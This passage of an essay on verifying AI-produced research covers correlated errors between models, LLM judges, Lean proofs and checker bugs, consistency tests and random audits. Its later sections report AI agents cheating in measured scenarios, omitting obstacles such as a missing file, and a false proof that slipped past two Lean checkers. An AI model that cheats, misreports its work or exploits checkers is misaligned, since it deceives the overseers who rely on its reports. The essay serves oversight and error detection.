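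Screening a paper is much quicker than checking it. If a careful check took one person a working day, checking September's papers would have taken about 1,900 people the whole month. Companies have the same problem with code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

One remedy is to have a model do the second check. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, did this when he estimated how much coding agents speed up Anthropic's researchers. He told readers that Claude had checked the mathematics but a second human had not. How useful that check is depends on how often Claude misses the errors that Kwa would miss. Two models could miss the same errors more often than a model and a person do.

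### What a repetition leaves in common

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method raises a model's score on a test by two points, but the method does nothing. The score rose because some of the test questions had leaked into the training data.

Running the same agent again changes little except its random choices in generating text. This could expose a slip that happens in one run out of ten, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A different model may avoid some of these mistakes. But if it uses the same test, it will find the same two points, and so will a person who repeats the experiment exactly. The original agent could discover the leak itself by writing new questions.

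| Repetition | What it can catch | What it leaves in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same method | Occasional slips | The model's habitual mistakes, the method and the data |
| Another model, same method | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes common to both models, the method and the data |
| Same model, another method | Faults in the first method, and in its data if the new method uses other data | The model's reading of the question |
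| A person, same method | Mistakes that models share but people do not | The method, the data and common human misconceptions |

AI systems are already good at exact repetition. A benchmark called CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. This makes it easy to find papers whose code does not produce the stated numbers. But a model that reruns the code can repeat errors in the original data and methods, just as Maskelyne's second computer could repeat the first's errors by using the same books and rules.

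### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers hoped to solve a similar problem with "N-version programming". Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a machine runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some safety systems used just two versions. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs gave different results.

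All this works best if separately written programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other.

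Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted program. Any difference counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000.

If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. By chance, these two programs would probably have shared no failures.

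The published counts can also be compared with the earlier arithmetic for two computers. A second program picked at random would have failed on about 1 in 54 of the inputs on which the first failed. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1 in 1,900.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to particular misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Distance prevented copying, as Maskelyne intended after Keech and Robbins copied from each other, but the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed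 all turned up at both universities.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students criticized the experiment, saying that the students had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. In their own experiment, two-person teams wrote six programs in six languages from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

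Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that the Los Angeles group had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed together, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The long specification also dictated many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ. The students' programs had failed far less often than those in an earlier Los Angeles experiment, where the average failure rate was 27 per cent, although that experiment may have used harder test cases.

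In the critics' figures, only two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical, but so were two of the five that later testing uncovered. Reading the code then revealed six more, all different. The numbers are small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suspicion that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the ones people tend to share. The person who writes the tests may overlook the same awkward case as the programmers.

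The best answer to the critics was another experiment, in which a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The group included one of the critics, John Kelly. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, they also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson concluded that a second version adds less reliability than a calculation based on independence would suggest, not that it is useless.

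### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, which can write, run and revise programs. They tried 69 combinations of agent, programming language and model, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 tests, and the researchers ran those on a million more.

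Two or more of the agents' programs failed together on 429 inputs, about 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected by chance. For the students' programs, the ratio was about ten. But this comparison makes the agents look better than they should, because an input on which 18 programs fail counts only once.

The results for voting show how concentrated the failures were. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and took the majority answer. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, and the average was 131. These figures fit if 18 of the programs failed on the same 419 inputs. There are 5,406 trios with at least two of those 18, and

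5,406 × 419 ÷ 17,296 = 131.

On that reading, a second program picked at random would have repeated about 15 per cent of the first one's failures. The figure for the students' programs was under 2 per cent.

Most of these failures came from the same geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. This circle is often larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), it has a radius of 4.25, but a circle of radius 2 covers all three. A crude search for a smaller circle would have revealed the mistake, even if the same model had written the search.

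Using a different agent helped only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for its usefulness. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. Choosing a better agent would have worked better than voting, because all eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex that entered the trial passed every test. But nobody would have known that in advance without a trusted program to compare them with.

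Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, a single program had an average reliability of 0.88. A vote among three programs raised this to 0.90, and a vote among five to 0.91. The three-program vote achieved 43 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, but only 27 per cent when all three programs came from the same model.

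Asking the model to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, barely changed which tests its programs failed. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Research also has many edge cases, and a second opinion would be most useful there.

### When models choose the same wrong answer

Two programs that fail on the same input may give different outputs, so these counts do not show how many errors were shared.

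Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors directly. They took many models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both had got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
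| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. This resembles the case of the Chinese logarithms, which had all of Vlacq's errors, and the two models most likely have a common origin.

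Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models, because a plausible wrong answer can mislead models as well as people. Someone relying on a second model to catch errors has the same problem either way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure is

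(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

so it is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for complete agreement. It also takes account of how much probability each model gave to each answer. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

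Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. The figures for today's models could be higher or lower, but the trend gives no reason to expect that better models' errors will be more independent.

### Models as judges

Researchers call a model that reviews another model's work a judge. It usually sees the finished answer and decides whether to accept it. It can accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, or reject a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

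Kim and colleagues tested this by marking models' answers against those of a judge model instead of the correct answers. With each judge, this method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company as the judge, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. If a judge is right on 80 per cent of the questions, for example, a model that answers every question correctly would score only 80 per cent.

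Goel and colleagues had nine judges, who did not see the solutions, mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

The same bias appeared between models from different families. The average correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to it was 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not prove that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing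 how capable it is.

Using a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the problem. A weaker judge is also an unreliable reviewer of a stronger researcher, because it may reject results that the stronger model is the first to get right.

### What a second model's agreement is worth

Suppose a model produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and a second, equally accurate model repeats the work. The value of its agreement depends on how many of the 100 it also gets wrong, and how often it then gives the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, and the table below uses that figure. The number of errors the models share will vary with the kind of work, so the table includes several values for it.

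| Second model also wrong on | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Both right | Shared errors | Error rate among agreed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 (independent) | 33% (random) | 810 | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| 10 of the 100 | 60% | 810 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 50 of the 100 | 60% | 850 | 30 | 3.4% |
| 80 of the 100 | 60% | 880 | 48 | 5.2% |

Before the second model runs, the odds that a result is right are 9 to 1. If the two models' errors were independent, agreement between them would raise the odds to 243 to 1. If the second model is also wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, agreement raises the odds to only about 28 to 1, which is still a real improvement but about a ninth of the odds with independent errors.

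Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when the only possible answers are true and false, because two wrong answers then always match. In the third row, the error rate among agreed results would then be 5.6 per cent. Agreement on a long number, such as a seven-figure table entry, is better evidence, though the calculations for χ Cephei agreed on a wrong number.

Better models would make fewer errors in total, but the second check might contribute less. Suppose each model is wrong on only 20 results in 1,000, and the second is wrong on 16 of the 20 that the first gets wrong. If 60 per cent of those 16 are again shared errors, about ten remain, down from 30. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first model, and the second only halves the error rate, from 2 per cent to about 1.

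Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement. In the third row of the table, the models disagree on 120 results, which include 70 of the first model's 100 errors. A person who read only those results would find most of these errors with about an eighth of the reading. This can be reason enough to run a second model when human time is scarce.

The remaining 30 errors are among the 880 results on which the models agree. In practice, researchers would have to estimate this number by checking a random sample of the agreed results using a method that does not depend on either model, such as a new experiment or a machine-checked proof. If all 200 results in a sample proved correct, the error rate among the rest would probably be below 1.5 per cent. That might justify relying on the two models for similar work.

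Overlap on a sample of easy results would be a poor guide to overlap on hard ones, because it grew on the edge cases tested by Nogueira and colleagues. A new version of either model would also need a new sample. The same tests could help in choosing which two models to use, because some pairs overlapped much less than others. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the excess of common failures was three times as large for the most similar pair as for the least similar.

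Sampling becomes impractical when errors must be extremely rare. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 agreed results are wrong takes about 3,000 checks with no errors. For critical aircraft systems, regulators expect no more than one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that programs fail independently at that level, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

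## Checking AI-produced proofs, experiments and papers without repeating them

A table-maker could check a column of figures by differencing it, without knowing who had calculated it or how. Some mathematical problems also have solutions that anyone can check without knowing where they came from. 3-SAT, for example, asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables, specifies a value for each, and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations to search, but anyone given a proposed solution can check it by reading through the list once.

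Few research results are as easy to check as a solution to a 3-SAT instance. A claim about the 3-SAT problem itself, for example, needs a different kind of test.

### A proof that a program can check

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that there is some constant c above zero for which every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, it is at most

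2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

for some constant C. The exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any c.

Nobody could confirm this by timing the algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store such an input, so all the evidence for the speed-up has to come from the proof.

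OpenAI published the proof as a paper and in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean, then the proof. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it.

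Checking a proof in Lean catches slips that readers easily miss. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the proof at the wrong sign, unless the proof didn't need that step.

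Formal proofs used to take too much work for routine use. Hales estimates that the one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking a proof is much faster than writing one. Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Preparing the code for checking can still require a large computer. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic had to lend an outside mathematician one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

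Much of the work of formal proof goes into details that people skip on paper. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from a well-known theorem about randomised algorithms. The proof needs n^k ÷ 2^n to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. This is true for long inputs, but if k is 3 it fails for every length from 2 to 9. A Lean proof has to deal with these cases separately, though a paper can ignore them.

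### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

The kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, so it cannot detect when that statement differs from what the author meant. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats such a mismatch as the main risk, ahead of bugs in Lean.

The refutation shows why someone has to read the formal statement. The time bound in OpenAI's Lean proof is slightly weaker than the one in its paper. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it still expresses the intended result, because the weaker bound also grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c. The machine-checked proof therefore refutes the hypothesis, but the paper's sharper bound still depends on the written argument. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali have posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to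 study the original.

A small slip can change what a statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version that fails to exclude zero, which Lean counts as a natural number. That version is false, because setting a, b and c to zero gives 0 + 0 = 0.

A model that tried to prove this version would fail, and somebody would probably look for the reason. Mistakes that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous because the proof still succeeds. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the rule that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 when a and b are zero or more. If an agent changes the condition to "1 or more", the kernel accepts a correct proof of a theorem that no longer covers a = 0.5. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that the statement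 isn't too strong, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

One paper in OpenAI's October release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results with Lean code (13 per cent), in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed so.

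Counting proved statements can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a public campaign to formalise methods of multiplying integers in fewer than n log n steps. The platform marked 254 of 289 entries and five of the ten main goals as proved. Only three of those five goals had been proved in full, and the proofs of the other two covered only fixed numerical cases. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 valid theorems but made no progress on the one it was supposed to prove.

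The Riemann Hypothesis was easier to handle because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it before anyone had a proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Newer theorems may need definitions that no expert has checked. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

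A formal proof of the right theorem may still differ from the written proof it is meant to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Substituting x = 0 shows the mistake, because the original expression gives 1 and the faulty factorisation gives −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, so a user who looked only at the result could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

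Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the difference does not matter to a reader who needs only the final theorem. But anyone who uses the four-derivative estimate in new work is relying on a result that the kernel has not checked.

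They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result does not show how often a specialist comparing the paper with the code would misjudge a particular lemma.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a definition. A week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, did examine that part but accepted it because of an unrelated bug.

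Two independent checkers had therefore accepted the same false proof for different reasons. This would rarely happen by chance, but someone had built the proof so that the old nanoda would let through what the kernel skipped. Estimates based on accidental errors do not apply when the work being checked may be exploiting the checkers. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura's team released a fix one hour after receiving the report.

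Lean now ships with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The compiler used to build con-leche could still have a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes how a colleague addressed this by using AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and proving that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to.

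If an important theorem has passed several of these checkers, a mistake is now more likely to be in its statement than in its proof.

### Comparing an experiment's numbers with each other

An experiment can't be fully checked by a program in the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a formal proof, because part of the evidence comes from the world. Some of its numbers still have to agree with each other, and a reader can check those without repeating the experiment. AI systems are already good at rerunning an experiment's code, but this tests only whether the code produces the published figures.

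Logs show what else the experimenter did. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes to a training method, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If the agent writes up only one of its 20 runs, every number in the paper may be correct, and rerunning the saved program with the same random settings will confirm them. The log of all 20 runs would show the selection. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI research systems for this kind of selection and three other faults, including leaked test data. They found that people with the code and logs could detect such faults far more effectively than those with only the paper. The logs have to come from software that the agent cannot edit.

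Checkers who have only the paper can use arithmetic. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers described one such method in *The GRIM Test* (2017). It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper gives the mean rating of 23 people as 3.49. The ratings must add up to a whole number, and 23 × 3.49 is 80.27, so the nearest possible totals are 80 and 81:

80 ÷ 23 = 3.478…, which rounds to 3.48

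81 ÷ 23 = 3.521…, which rounds to 3.52

No set of 23 whole-number ratings can have a mean of 3.49. The mean, the number of people or the description of the data must be wrong, though the test cannot show which.

With 23 people, only 23 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so the test would catch about 77 per cent of means typed at random. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test is useless. Brown and Heathers could apply it to 71 psychology papers, and about half had at least one impossible mean. They obtained the data for nine of those papers and found a reporting error in all nine.

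The method suits AI research too, because a test score is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. On a test with 198 questions, 149 right answers give 75.3 per cent and 150 give 75.8, so a single run cannot score 75.5. But if the researchers averaged five runs, there are 990 answers and almost any score to one decimal place is possible. A checker has to know how many runs there were before calling a score impossible.

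Other programs recompute a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, from the figures printed beside it. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) did this for papers in eight psychology journals in *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*. Half of the papers they could test had at least one p-value that did not match those figures, and one in eight had a mismatch large enough that it might have changed the conclusion.

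An inconsistency, like an irregular fourth difference, is a reason to ask a question. For instance, Xena estimates that 45 per cent of OpenAI's 722 papers, or about 325, came with Lean code, but later counts 290 theorems with code. The 45 per cent may be a loose estimate, or some theorems may belong to more than one paper.

These tests are good at finding reporting mistakes but much weaker at detecting bad data, because means calculated from invented ratings will pass GRIM as easily as means from real ones.

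### How well AI systems find errors in papers

Most mistakes in papers do not break a rule of arithmetic, so people have tried having a model check the whole paper. Guijin Son and colleagues tested this in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). Their test, SPOT, uses 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors (its recall), and only 6.1 per cent of the problems it reported matched a known error (its precision). At those rates, a single pass over the papers would find about 19 errors and produce nearly 300 other reports to investigate. Some of those reports might be genuine mistakes missing from the list of known errors, in which case the true precision was higher. When Son and colleagues ran the models eight times, the models rarely found the same errors again.

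In December 2025 Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in *To Err Is Human* that they had used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, a precision of 83 per cent. These results are better than the earlier ones on SPOT, but the two aren't directly comparable because most of the mistakes were minor and SPOT had included only serious ones. The 83 per cent also doesn't measure how many mistakes GPT-5 missed.

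More recent figures, from November 2026, concern the narrower task of judging whether Lean code correctly states the result in a paper. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study called LeanTrail, in which 17.9 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's approvals were wrong because the formal statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never approved a statement it should have rejected, but it recognised only 52.4 per cent of the correct ones. A team using GPT-6 Sol could rely on its approvals, at least for similar material, but would have to read nearly half of the correct statements itself. A team using Gemini would have to recheck everything it approved, because nothing marked which approvals were wrong.

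An error-finder can be useful even if it misses many errors or often raises false alarms, depending on how people use its reports. People have to spend time reading false alarms. Missed errors matter more if people treat a paper with no reports against it as correct.

### Invented references

References can be miscopied, much as figures were when clerks copied them by hand. An author may get the year or volume number wrong, and later authors repeat the mistake without opening the original. Language models also cite works that do not exist, often with plausible authors and a real journal.

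For *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. Of GPT-4's references to real works, 24 per cent had substantial errors. Models that can search for sources should do much better, but in January 2026 GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

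A program can check that a paper's references exist by looking up each title, author list and identifier in a library database. This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. The program will sometimes flag a real but obscure work that the database lacks.

An invented reference can also reveal where a text came from, just as Vlacq's misprints revealed which tables were copied from his. If two papers cite the same non-existent article, their authors probably copied from one another or used related models. But looking up a reference only confirms that the work exists. Someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it, which is closer to checking the paper itself.

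### Arguments with nothing to test them against

Some research, including much of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend), produces neither a theorem nor a measurement. For example, a researcher might argue that a model trained to be honest in small matters will stay honest when it could gain a lot by lying.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work that tries to raise a score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research. Anyone can read a score, and experiments give scientists some feedback, but even experts often disagree about what a good answer looks like in conceptual research. People who cannot tell good work from bad cannot reliably train a model to produce good work, or notice when it is producing persuasive nonsense.

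Translating the argument into Lean would not help much. Lean's kernel could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but people who reject the argument usually dispute a premise or the meaning of a word such as "honest". The argument also has no neighbouring entries to compare it with, as a number in a table does. A wrong claim about honesty under temptation can be consistent with everything else a researcher believes.

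Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, was more optimistic in *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment* (2022). He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. A reader can often spot the flaw in a proposal that would have taken months to devise, so people could leave generating ideas to AI systems and concentrate on judging them.

The disagreement is partly about which errors matter. Leike is surely right that people recognize many bad arguments as soon as they read them. But if they reject only those, the remaining errors will be ones that people tend to miss, and a larger supply of arguments will contain more of them. Carlsmith thought that automated empirical work should come first and could make it easier to trust AI with conceptual questions later.

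A reader can test an argument by applying the same reasoning to a case where the answer is known, just as Romanus tested the *Opus Palatinum* with an identity. If an argument that a new training method is safe would apply equally well to an old method that failed, something is wrong with the argument. The reader can also ask the researcher to name an observation that would count against it. Both tests can expose a bad argument, but an argument that passes them may still be wrong.

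### Results without neighbours, and agents that misreport

Most theorems and experiments also lack closely related results that would help check them, because knowing that one hypothesis is true rarely tells you whether the next one is. A surprising result may be a mistake or a discovery. If checkers had queried only surprising claims in theoretical computer science, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have been near the top of their list.

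Some experimental results can be checked for smoothness, as tables were. A model's error usually falls smoothly as researchers train it on more data, so a point far off the curve is worth rechecking. But a fault that affects all the points, such as leaked test questions, would leave the curve smooth, just as a wrong constant left the differences of a table undisturbed.

The other important difference is that an agent may misreport what it did. Table-makers had this problem too, when Keech and Robbins copied from each other, but their checks mainly looked for honest mistakes. Gray Swan, a security company, began publishing measurements of cheating by AI agents in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which an agent cheated ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates in ordinary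 research could be higher or lower, but the gap suggests that some agents' work needs much more checking than others'.

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

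Suppose a missing file held a third of the data for an experiment, and the agent analysed the rest without mentioning it. The code would run, the means would pass the GRIM test, and the numbers would match the analysis logs. To find the omission, a checker would have to compare the number of records used with the number planned, or notice in the system log that a file had failed to open. Someone has to plan this check in advance, because nothing in the finished paper would show that data were missing.

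### Random audits

Auditors don't have to guess where the problems are, because they pick some finished jobs at random and examine them thoroughly, with access to the files and logs as well as the report. The agent should not be able to predict which jobs the auditors will choose, or it could behave well only on those.

The table below uses Gray Swan's rates to show how many jobs an auditor would have to examine for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case of cheating. It assumes that the auditor always recognises cheating.

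| Agent | Runs with cheating | Jobs to audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

A small audit is enough to rule out the worst agents, but it gives much less reassurance about the best one. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8 per cent of its jobs, an auditor who examined 100 of them would find no cheating 45 per cent of the time. An auditor who recognised only half of the cases would need to examine about 750 jobs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a case.

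Audits work best for results that someone can confirm or refute by close examination. A more thorough reading of a conceptual argument may only produce another opinion. Audits are also slow, so it makes sense to audit every result that a lot depends on and a sample of the rest.

### Deliberately planted errors

Another way to measure a checking system is to insert errors at known positions and count how many it finds. Lean's developers test their checkers in a similar way. They added the trick behind the false Collatz proof to a public collection of tests, so anyone can see whether a checker accepts it.

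Planted errors can also be used to estimate the number of genuine ones. The list of planted errors takes the place of one reader in the two-reader method. Suppose someone plants 50 errors among 1,000 results, and the checker finds 40 of them, or 80 per cent, along with 24 genuine errors. If it finds genuine errors equally well, there were 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 of them, and six remain undetected.

It is difficult to plant errors that are as hard to find as the genuine ones. Changing a plus to a minus is easy, but the change is also fairly easy to notice. Weakening a theorem in a way that looks natural, or leaving out inconvenient experimental runs, takes more skill. If the checker finds only 40 per cent of the genuine errors, the 24 it found came from a total of 60 and 36 remain, even though its results on the planted errors would have looked just as good.

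Son and colleagues avoided this in SPOT by using errors that had appeared in print. But people had already found those errors, so they may be easier to find than the ones nobody has found. Old errors also become less useful once models have been trained on text about the corrections. Whoever plants errors must keep an exact list and remove every one afterwards, since table-makers introduced many new mistakes while correcting old ones.

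A random audit can show whether the planted errors were too easy. In the example, 976 of the 1,000 results remain after the checker removes the 24 it found wrong. If six of them are wrong, an audit of 200 should turn up about one. If 36 are wrong, it should turn up about seven, and the auditor would know not to trust the 80 per cent. The auditor could then model the next set of planted errors on those seven.
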